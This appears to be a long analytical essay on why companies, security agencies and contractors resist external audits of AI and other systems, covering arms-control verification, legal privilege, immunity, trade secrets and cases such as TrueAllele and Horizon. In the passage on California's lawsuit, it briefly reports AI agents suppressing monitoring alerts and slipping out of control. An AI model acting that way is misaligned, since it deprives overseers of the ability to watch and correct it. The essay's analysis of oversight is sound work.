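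In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that faces a constant threat of revolt has to keep sharing its wealth, so people can believe its promises without getting the vote. They suggest that this helps explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became fully democratic. By the same reasoning, a company's pledge to accept audits, made during a scandal, deserves less trust if the pressure is likely to fade. To be believed, the company would have to give auditors rights that it can't withdraw a year later.

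Tom Ginsburg's 2003 book *Judicial Review in New Democracies* explains independent courts as insurance against losing power. A party that may soon be in opposition wants judges who can protect it from the next government, while one sure of winning every election would rather not have judges who can overrule it. South Korea created a powerful constitutional court when no party could be confident of winning. In Taiwan, where one party dominated for decades, the court gained strength more gradually as competition grew.

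Daniel Berliner applies similar reasoning to freedom of information laws, which let citizens request government records. His 2014 article *The Political Origins of Transparency* compares when countries passed such laws and finds that governments were more likely to do so when the opposition was a credible challenger and control of the executive had changed hands often in recent years. Ministers who may soon lose access to the files have a reason to guarantee access for everyone. Berliner and Aaron Erlich later found a similar pattern among Mexican states, which are easier to compare because they share a national government and much of their history. But political competition may come with other changes, such as a stronger press, that also encourage openness.

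These theories suggest that a government expecting defeat might support audits of how security agencies use AI, so that its successors can't secretly turn the systems against it. But it would probably prefer the audits to cover only what happens after it leaves, because guarding against a future government gives it much less reason to reveal its own past. Companies don't face elections, but one that expects to fall behind may want outsiders to audit whoever takes the lead.

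### What happens when findings reach a court

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

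Some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company told the attorney general's office about the 80-odd losses of control, more than it had disclosed publicly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta, the attorney general, cited both the company's report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company could easily conclude that publishing less is safer.

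However, the state also attacks OpenAI for saying too little. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. There is no sign that Bonta promised leniency, so the suit is not an example of a broken promise. The suit's effect on other companies may depend on whether the court treats OpenAI's disclosures as a reason for leniency or mainly as evidence against OpenAI.

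Even if Bonta had offered leniency, he could not have promised it on behalf of other enforcers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, and an unnamed source said it also plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in.

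Suppose three enforcers each promise leniency, and a company thinks each will keep its word with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all three will is about 0.73, just below the 0.75 in the earlier example, so the company would refuse the audit even though it considers each enforcer quite trustworthy.

Enforcers can also use an audit as evidence of what a company knew. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, the state's attorney general accused the company of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). An evaluator's report is an external warning, so a company that receives one and doesn't act on it may be in a worse legal position than one that never asked for an audit.

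Refusing an audit doesn't guarantee that the facts will stay hidden. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

In the earlier example, refusing cost the incumbent nothing. Suppose instead that a damaging fault has a one in four chance of coming out without an audit, at the same cost of 100. Refusing is then worth −10, and the incumbent accepts if it thinks the promise will hold with probability 0.5 or more. If the chance of exposure without an audit reached three in four, it would accept with no promise. Strong powers of investigation can therefore make voluntary audits more attractive, even though prosecutors may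 use the findings.

### Legal privilege

Companies can try to keep findings out of court without relying on anyone's promise. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. A company may therefore have its law firm hire the investigators. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company that shares a report with outsiders may lose the protection. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give an outside firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank, partly because it would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

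Legal privilege can also make an investigation less useful. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a 2023 article by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods on the handling of data breaches, found that lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who in the company could read their conclusions. An AI audit under the same rules might reassure the company's lawyers while its engineers never learned what to fix. The public would learn even less, because publishing the report could end the privilege.

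### Immunity for disclosed faults

A legislature could instead give companies immunity for faults they disclose to an auditor. One objection is that this removes much of the reason for the audit. A company that can avoid any penalty by disclosing a fault has less reason to prevent it, and people harmed by the fault may get nothing.

Immunity weakens deterrence more when the authorities would have found more of the faults without it. Suppose a safeguard costs 15 and cuts the chance of a serious fault from 0.4 to 0.1. If every fault led to a penalty of 100, the safeguard would save the company 30 in expected penalties, so it would be worth buying. Under full immunity it would save nothing in penalties. But if the company refused audits and the authorities discovered only one fault in five, the safeguard would save 6, and the company still wouldn't buy it. Immunity would then weaken deterrence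 only a little, and the public would at least learn about the fault.

Immunity can also obstruct cases that prosecutors could have brought without it. The White House aide Oliver North testified to Congress in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, under a guarantee that prosecutors would not use his testimony against him. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. An AI company with such immunity could disclose everything it could think of, then argue that any later evidence against it came from its disclosure.

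More limited immunity avoids some of these problems. Under a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2000, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through its own systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. A similar rule for AI could waive the civil penalties that California is seeking from OpenAI but still let courts order better safeguards and take away profits.

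Poland's 1997 law, by contrast, imposed a legal penalty only for lying. Former informers who admitted it could stay in public life, while those caught making a false declaration faced a ten-year ban from office. Kaminski and Nalepa use a decision-making model to show that this kind of procedure is better than relying on the files at identifying collaborators whose files no longer exist. It might suit AI for the same reason, since some of the most important evidence about a company may be in its employees' memories. But it works only if people think they might be caught lying, so auditors would still need enough access to check what the company tells them.

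Any such immunity would have to bind everyone who could use the findings. A California statute could restrain the state's attorney general but not the FTC. Congress could bind the FTC and, if it overrode state law, also the states and private plaintiffs. But a later Congress could repeal the protection for future disclosures, and no statute could stop customers from leaving after they read the report.

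## Why security agencies say inspection would reveal too much

Suppose an army uses AI to find missile launchers in satellite images. An outside auditor tests the system and reports publicly that it finds 95% of launchers in open desert but only 40% of those parked under trees. The public now knows how well the system works, but an enemy who reads the report also learns that launchers are harder to detect under trees.

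The strongest argument security agencies have against external audits is that an inspector who can verify what a system does also learns what it can't do, and that knowledge can reach an enemy. A company can usually fix a published flaw in a commercial product before it causes much harm. An agency may need months of new data to fix a blind spot, and an enemy that knows about it can move its launchers there in a day.

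Besides test results, inspection could expose training data, which could reveal whose messages an agency intercepts or where its satellites look. Facts that seem harmless alone may also be useful in combination, an idea that American lawyers call the mosaic theory. A list of the languages that an agency's translation system handles badly, read alongside its job advertisements, might show which countries the agency struggles to follow.

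Each inspector is also one more person whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. If each of 20 inspectors independently had a 1% chance of leaking over five years, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Agencies already run this risk with their own staff and contractors. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large number of secret American files in 2013, worked for a contractor. Agencies try to limit the damage by showing most employees only what their jobs require, but an auditor who has to judge the whole organisation must see much more.

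### When no level of access will do

Political scientists have studied this problem in arms control. Two rival states could both save money by agreeing not to arm, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame a "transparency-security trade-off", in which the access needed to verify that a state is complying also reveals weaknesses that its rival could use. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look anywhere.

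Their model has a monitoring state and another state that might arm. Each round goes as follows:

1. The monitor either takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers to settle whatever the two are disputing.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret. Trying costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
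4. If the attempt fails, the monitor still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the state is open to inspection.

Under a deal, the monitor offers generous terms as long as it detects no cheating. The other state complies if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. Without the model's discount for future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

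Here S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, and G is how much better off the other state would be if it armed successfully than if it were punished. The term in brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light, because a state that succeeds in arming reveals that it has to gain bargaining power.

Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 20. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 8, and the monitor must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a failed attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

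A deal must also meet a security requirement, because inspection may improve the monitor's military position so much that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the deal. In the model, a deal fails if the amounts each side could get by breaking it add up to more than the deal is worth.

Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying. If they learned only that, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible. The table gives invented figures for two states. Each must accept enough access to give inspectors at least a 0.33 chance of detecting a violation, and neither can safely reveal information with a military value above 15.

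| Access | Chance of detection | Value revealed if other secrets are elsewhere | Value revealed if other secrets share the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written declarations | 0.10 | 1 | 5 |
| Visits to one site | 0.40 | 8 | 22 |
| Visits to any site | 0.90 | 25 | 60 |

A state can accept visits to one site if it keeps its other secrets elsewhere. If those secrets are at the same site, declarations are safe but prove too little, and the visits that would prove enough also reveal too much. The two rivals then fail to reach a deal that would have left both better off.

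### The trade-off in the history of arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it didn't want France to find out how little it could do to keep its promise of protection.

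In a more disturbing case, Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

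Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That's hard to know, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. But the case is a good warning against treating a refusal of inspection as an admission of guilt.

Narrower inspections can also ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. Negotiators later agreed on more limited inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The resulting 1987 treaty eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

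Soviet political leaders also had to change their minds. According to the memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman used, they concluded that their military was resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats the trade-off between transparency and security as the main obstacle and domestic politics as secondary. Leaders mostly learn how dangerous an inspection would be from the organisation that would be inspected, and that organisation can exaggerate the danger.

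### The inspection protocol that the United States rejected in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add them. Under the 2001 draft, members would have declared certain laboratories and factories, let inspectors visit a random selection of them, and faced an investigation if another member accused them of cheating.

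In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government couldn't support the draft even with amendments. He argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The military worry was that inspectors in biodefence laboratories would learn which diseases American vaccines and detectors could not handle. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn about valuable microbe strains and production methods.

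The military and commercial objections supported each other because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. A search thorough enough to find a hidden weapons programme would also have to examine legitimate factories closely.

Mahley complained that the inspections were both too weak and too intrusive. Both complaints can be true in Coe and Vaynman's model, because the access a country can safely give may be less than the access its rivals need. But a government that simply didn't want inspectors could make the same two complaints. Britain had run trial inspections in the 1990s and thought that companies could protect their secrets during a visit.

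In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but some arms-control specialists doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention allowed all of it. Inspectors might have exposed military weaknesses as well as conduct that other countries would have challenged. The projects don't prove why the United States rejected the convention's proposed inspection protocol, but they show how hard it is to separate a wish to hide weaknesses from a wish to avoid such challenges.

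### How managed access tries to solve the problem

The usual reply to these objections is managed access, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has detailed rules for it. When another country demands an inspection, the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

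In the table above, visits to a site that also held other secrets revealed information worth 22. If covering the equipment cut that to 12 without changing the 0.40 chance of detection, the state could accept the visits. But a cover may also hide the violation and so lower the chance of detection. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a real dispute.

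British and Norwegian scientists working on nuclear disarmament built a prototype device that measures an object's radiation and shows inspectors only whether the object matches what the owner declared. But the owner has to trust that the device doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it to show a match.

Managed access should be easier when an agency's own country does the inspecting, because Coe and Vaynman's problem arises largely from the monitor being a rival that might attack. They suggest a third party could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state complied, if both sides trusted the third party to be honest and keep secrets. Similarly, an auditor with a security clearance could test on the agency's premises whether a surveillance system ranks people by religion, and publish only the answer. The agency would still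 have to worry about leaks.

Some findings will still be dangerous to reveal, however carefully the auditor obtained them. The fact that a system misses launchers under trees, for example, may have to stay in a secret report, and it then matters a great deal who receives that report.

### Verifying agreements about AI between states

Researchers have begun to design inspections for a future treaty on AI. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full account of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that the records match. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could train a model on a hidden stock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues,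 adds satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and visits to data centres and chip factories.

A limit on the largest training runs is a bit like a limit on battleships in that large data centres are hard to hide, because they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. But a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or running a shopping website. Inspectors could learn more by repeating part of a training run, though they would need access to data and model weights that governments and companies guard closely.

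*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how states try to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. It argues that agreements are hardest to reach when outsiders can't easily tell the two apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both armies and the economy. AI seems to fit that description well. An inspector looking for a banned military use would have to examine ordinary software, and might see a lot of other military work.

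Major powers also have reason to fear how quickly a rival could gain from cheating. If the chance of success each round in the earlier example were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the expected gain from cheating would rise from 8 to 18, and the monitor would need a detection chance of about 0.88 instead of 0.33. That would require letting inspectors visit any site, which would reveal too much even for the state that keeps its other secrets elsewhere. So leaders who expect AI to be more decisive in war will demand more inspection of others but may be able to offer less themselves.

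A country that believes it is ahead may resist inspection to keep its lead. Open societies also reveal more through their press and courts, so they may want inspections that a more secretive rival would find threatening. For that reason, the United States tended to favour inspections during the Cold War, while the Soviet Union tended to resist them.

Still, refusal isn't inevitable. Better satellites helped the superpowers agree to limit missiles in 1972 after an earlier attempt had failed. A change of leader or social unrest may also make arms control possible by creating uncertainty about a rival, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

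### Weber on official secrets

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the sociologist Max Weber argued that officials get much of their power from knowing things their political masters don't, and therefore keep far more secret than their work requires. He accepted that diplomacy and military affairs need some secrecy, but he thought bureaucracies also resist parliamentary investigations because a poorly informed parliament is weak.

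Weber's officials would object to an inspector even if their jobs were secure, because the inspector's knowledge would let ministers or legislators argue with them. This differs from the political replacement effect, in which people fear losing office.

An American court case offers some support. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. Citing security, the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court turned them down in 2005, partly because details about the aircraft might have seemed sensitive when the Air Force first refused.

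The case shows why Weber's claim is hard to test. The report would have embarrassed the Air Force, yet someone applying the mosaic theory could have withheld it in good faith. A fairer test would have an outsider with a security clearance read a random sample of secret documents and judge which would do real harm if released. The outsider would agree with most of the agencies' decisions if they mostly hid what was dangerous. If secrecy mainly served their power, embarrassing documents would be secret more often than other equally dangerous ones.

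### What governments require of their own agencies

American rules changed considerably in June 2026. Until then, agencies worked under a framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The framework banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. Agencies also had to list these uses every year, though their own officials could waive some requirements.

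The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". In it, President Trump argued that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors pressed ahead. The memorandum still requires rigorous testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that their organisations respect civil liberties, with accountability running through the chain of command to elected leaders.

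That is a serious theory of accountability, but it doesn't involve an external audit. A commander answers to a superior who may also want the system in use quickly. The 2024 framework didn't provide for external audits either, and relied on officials inside the agencies. The new memorandum therefore removed specific internal checks but left agencies about as closed to outsiders as before.

It is hard to know how much will replace those checks. The White House ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both due within 90 days. Agencies must also submit standard testing methods, which they will publish only "where appropriate". A protection that appears only in the annex might work well, but the public couldn't tell. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*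 (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure no company can disable or block a system the military depends on, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A commander can reasonably want weapons that a supplier can't switch off during a battle. But this requirement means that a company that discovered an agency misusing its model would have less power to stop the misuse.

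A separate order in June 2026 dealt with voluntary classified testing of companies' AI models. This testing may help the government find dangerous abilities early, but outsiders can't learn much from it because they never see the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian body for testing AI, has also reportedly been asked to stop publishing its assessments. There is a security case for withholding the details of a model's hacking abilities, but it is harder to see why the center would need to withhold a whole assessment when it could leave out the dangerous parts.

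The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The stated reasons are mostly legal. EU treaties leave national security to member states, and lawmakers thought international law was a better fit for military AI. The exclusion therefore isn't good evidence that inspection would be dangerous. The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion, so the Act can apply if a police force uses a system that a company built for the army.

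### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and doesn't answer to the Defense Department, did examine some of the Pentagon's AI in 2026. A Senate committee asked it to review how the department was applying its "Responsible AI" policy, and GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October.

The policy rests on six principles on matters such as oversight and testing, which the Pentagon adopted in 2021. They are in a memo, so they don't bind staff as a formal instruction would. A 2022 plan set out 64 pieces of work to put the principles into practice.

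GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including systems that identify targets. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, the survey ran from June to August 2025 and produced these answers:

- Six respondents had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any.
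- Four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Some of the ten were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, so a project missing a safeguard may not have reached that step yet. The officials were also answering about their own projects. GAO could report that seven of them expected monitoring, but it couldn't establish from a survey that the monitoring works.

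The findings about the central oversight office are firmer, because they rest on staff numbers and records. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, Military Times reports, and 29 of the 64 planned pieces of work remained incomplete by April. A council meant to solve problems across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

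Secrecy doesn't explain these failures very well. An enemy would gain little from learning that a Pentagon post was vacant, and the officials didn't claim otherwise. They told GAO that the council had stopped meeting because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. They also thought the office was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. The department didn't have a complete list of its own AI projects either. Officials thought the true number was probably above 378, and the department is unlikely to have been deliberately hiding projects that its central office hadn't counted.

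A change in priorities probably explains some of the rest, but some of the neglect came before it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and said in a speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The council had stopped meeting more than a year earlier, under the Biden administration, and GAO finished its survey months before the order.

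GAO, an auditor from outside the department, surveyed it about targeting and surveillance systems and published answers that would be of little use to an enemy. This suggests that the trade-off between inspection and secrecy is mild for questions about management, such as whether anyone monitors a system or has the job of checking it. The trade-off may still be severe for questions about performance, such as which targets the system misses. GAO didn't test that, and an agency could accept every audit of its management and still reasonably refuse to publish its error rates.

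A cleared auditor who reported in secret to Congress could examine even performance. The Defense Department's inspector general has published a redacted report on AI governance, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, so the Pentagon already has some practice at separating what the public can read from what it can't. But an inspector general works inside the department, and a similar arrangement with outsiders would require more trust.

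The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's recommendations that it give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage. By 22 October it had done neither, and it didn't answer NPR's question about when it would. Agreeing to a recommendation takes little effort. GAO still lists as open an earlier recommendation that the department put someone in charge of defining and identifying its AI workforce, although the department produced a plan for this in August 2024.

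## Why contractors claim their systems are trade secrets

An agency that agreed to an audit might still be unable to show the auditor how its system works, because the code belongs to a contractor. Unlike the agency, which is accountable to the public at least in principle, the contractor answers to its customers and owners, and it treats the code, the training data and often the error rates as its property.

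Contractors that refuse to let outside auditors examine their systems usually do so by calling them trade secrets. A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors don't have it. The law protects a trade secret for as long as the owner keeps it secret, whereas a patent lasts about 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention. A contractor can patent its general method and keep the code secret. Outsiders can then read how the system should work but can't check the code to see whether it does.

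### What the secrecy protects

Trade secrecy encourages companies to build things that are expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Suppose a company spends $40 million on a system and hopes to sell it to five agencies for $10 million each. If a rival could copy the code and charge $2 million, the company would lose most of its investment, and a company that expected this wouldn't build the system. Agencies also benefit from having several bidders, and some companies might stop bidding if every public contract required them to open their code. A court also can't restore secrecy once competitors have read the code.

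People who know how a system works may also learn to evade it. If a benefits agency's software checks every claim above $5,000 and that threshold becomes public, fraudsters will claim $4,900. The risk depends on the system, and it is lower for software that interprets DNA, because people can't change their DNA after reading the code.

These arguments are much stronger for keeping code secret than for keeping error rates secret. A competitor who hears that a face recognition system misidentifies one person in 500 learns little about how to build one. The vendor might lose sales if the figure came out, but only because customers would know how accurate the system was. Even so, Oracle and other database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission.

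A company can show its code to an auditor who must keep it confidential without making the code public. Companies accept such arrangements when they sue each other over patents.

### When nobody can explain a decision

In the 2010s, Houston's school district rated teachers with scores from a program owned by the software company SAS, and teachers who scored badly could lose their jobs. SAS kept the calculations secret from both the teachers and the district. A teacher who thought her score was wrong could complain to the district, but the district couldn't recalculate it. SAS could have explained the score, but the district made the decisions about dismissal.

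In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. He suggested that SAS could keep its secrets, because a court could instead stop the district from dismissing people over scores nobody could check. The district later settled on roughly those terms. This approach gives agencies a reason to demand access before they buy, since they might otherwise pay for a system they can't use.

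### The challenge to TrueAllele

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey chose a different remedy and ordered disclosure. In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Traditional DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the samples from the gun didn't meet the criteria for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company whose TrueAllele program interprets small or mixed samples, and the company's analysis linked him to the revolver as well.

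TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did. If those probabilities were 0.02 and 0.00002, the ratio would be 1,000.

Before a New Jersey jury could hear this evidence, a judge had to decide whether experts in the relevant fields generally accepted the method. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, spent two days testifying for the prosecution. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, any outside software it relied on, and records of its design, testing, faults and changes. The defence also asked for the data from the company's validation studies, including unexpected results.

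Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten similar products, and that the published studies were enough to judge the program. The company did offer an inspection, on these terms:

- An expert could read the code on the company's computer, under supervision and video surveillance.
- The expert could take notes only by hand and had to surrender them afterwards.
- Any breach of the agreement would bring an automatic $1 million penalty.

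Cybergenetics later let the expert keep the notes but would not drop the $1 million penalty for a breach, and prosecutors wanted the defence to carry $3 million of insurance. An expert who saw even a 2% chance of an accidental breach would face an expected cost of $20,000.

The defence proposed a court order instead. Its expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, would use a stand-alone computer but could run the software tools he needed and copy relevant lines into his report. Nobody with an interest in a competing product could see the code, and a court could punish anyone who deliberately leaked it. The two sides couldn't agree, and in June 2020 the trial judge refused the defence's request.

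The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. It ordered the prosecution to produce the code and related records under a protective order, with details to be written by the trial judge. Future defendants must show a particular need for such material. Judges are to consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case.

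The court's main reason was that software based on a sound scientific method can still have faulty code. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had carried out 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, but none had examined whether the code did what its designers intended. Perlin had written six of the seven that appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Eighteen other courts had refused to order independent review, but the New Jersey judges thought those courts had relied too heavily on Perlin's testimony and on one another.

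Testing is also less conclusive for this kind of program than for a breathalyser, because a breathalyser's reading can be compared with a blood sample, while a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. There was also a worrying precedent in New York. The city had used its own DNA program in thousands of prosecutions before outsiders read the code and found an undocumented step that removed some data from the calculation, and the city abandoned the program.

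Perlin's terms allowed an expert reviewing the code only a pen and paper. His own evidence counted against those terms, because he had estimated that reading the 170,000 lines at ten an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court concluded that an expert could not do a meaningful review that way.

Some other evidence is disputed. The judges cited coding errors in a rival program, STRmix, though they acknowledged that testing had found them before anyone read the code. STRmix (2021) responded that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the local prosecutor asked the court to reconsider on the grounds that it had relied on incorrect information. In a later case, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey accused one of the defence's supporting experts of misrepresenting the errors.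 All of these critics had a stake in the software, but they are right that testing can find some faults without the code. The New York program is better evidence for code review, because it had also passed validation studies.

By the time of the appeal, the two sides were mostly arguing about the terms of access. New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure wouldn't harm the prosecution. The case therefore supports managed access and shows how a vendor can offer access too restricted to be useful. But the ruling covers only criminal defendants facing evidence from novel DNA software, so it gives no rights to a traveller whom a secret system flags at an airport.

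### How knowledge of Horizon's faults stayed inside

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran, in its branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office made the subpostmaster who ran the branch repay the difference, and it often prosecuted. By 2015 it had won convictions against roughly 700 people for theft, fraud or false accounting.

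Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Subpostmasters could not see the log or the alterations. Helpline staff at the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010. Fujitsu and Post Office staff had recently discussed a fault that had affected about 60 branches, and had recorded in their meeting notes that it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The Post Office's lawyers received information about the fault before the trial, but the defence did not. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

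In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office wrote that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Jenkins has since said that nobody properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness but didn't tell the people it had already convicted. It had also hired outside accountants, Second Sight. They reported two faults in 2013 and kept asking for more documents, and the Post Office ended their work in 2015.

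The facts came out mainly because 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued. The Post Office resisted handing over the error log, arguing that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. After seeing thousands of Fujitsu's records, the judge ruled in 2019 that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024.

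Trade secrecy was only part of the problem here. Fujitsu had a valuable contract to protect, and the Post Office was prosecuting people using evidence from a system it had spent years defending. English courts also presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence that they didn't. Defendants needed Fujitsu's records to find that evidence, but were unlikely to get them without already having some evidence of a fault. New Jersey's requirement to show a particular need could put defendants in the same position. Pickett avoided this because he had an expert and could point to faults in similar programs.

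The Post Office and Fujitsu each knew enough to doubt the prosecutions, so giving the Post Office more access would not have been enough. Someone independent of both needed to see the error log.

### Military contracts and what they could require

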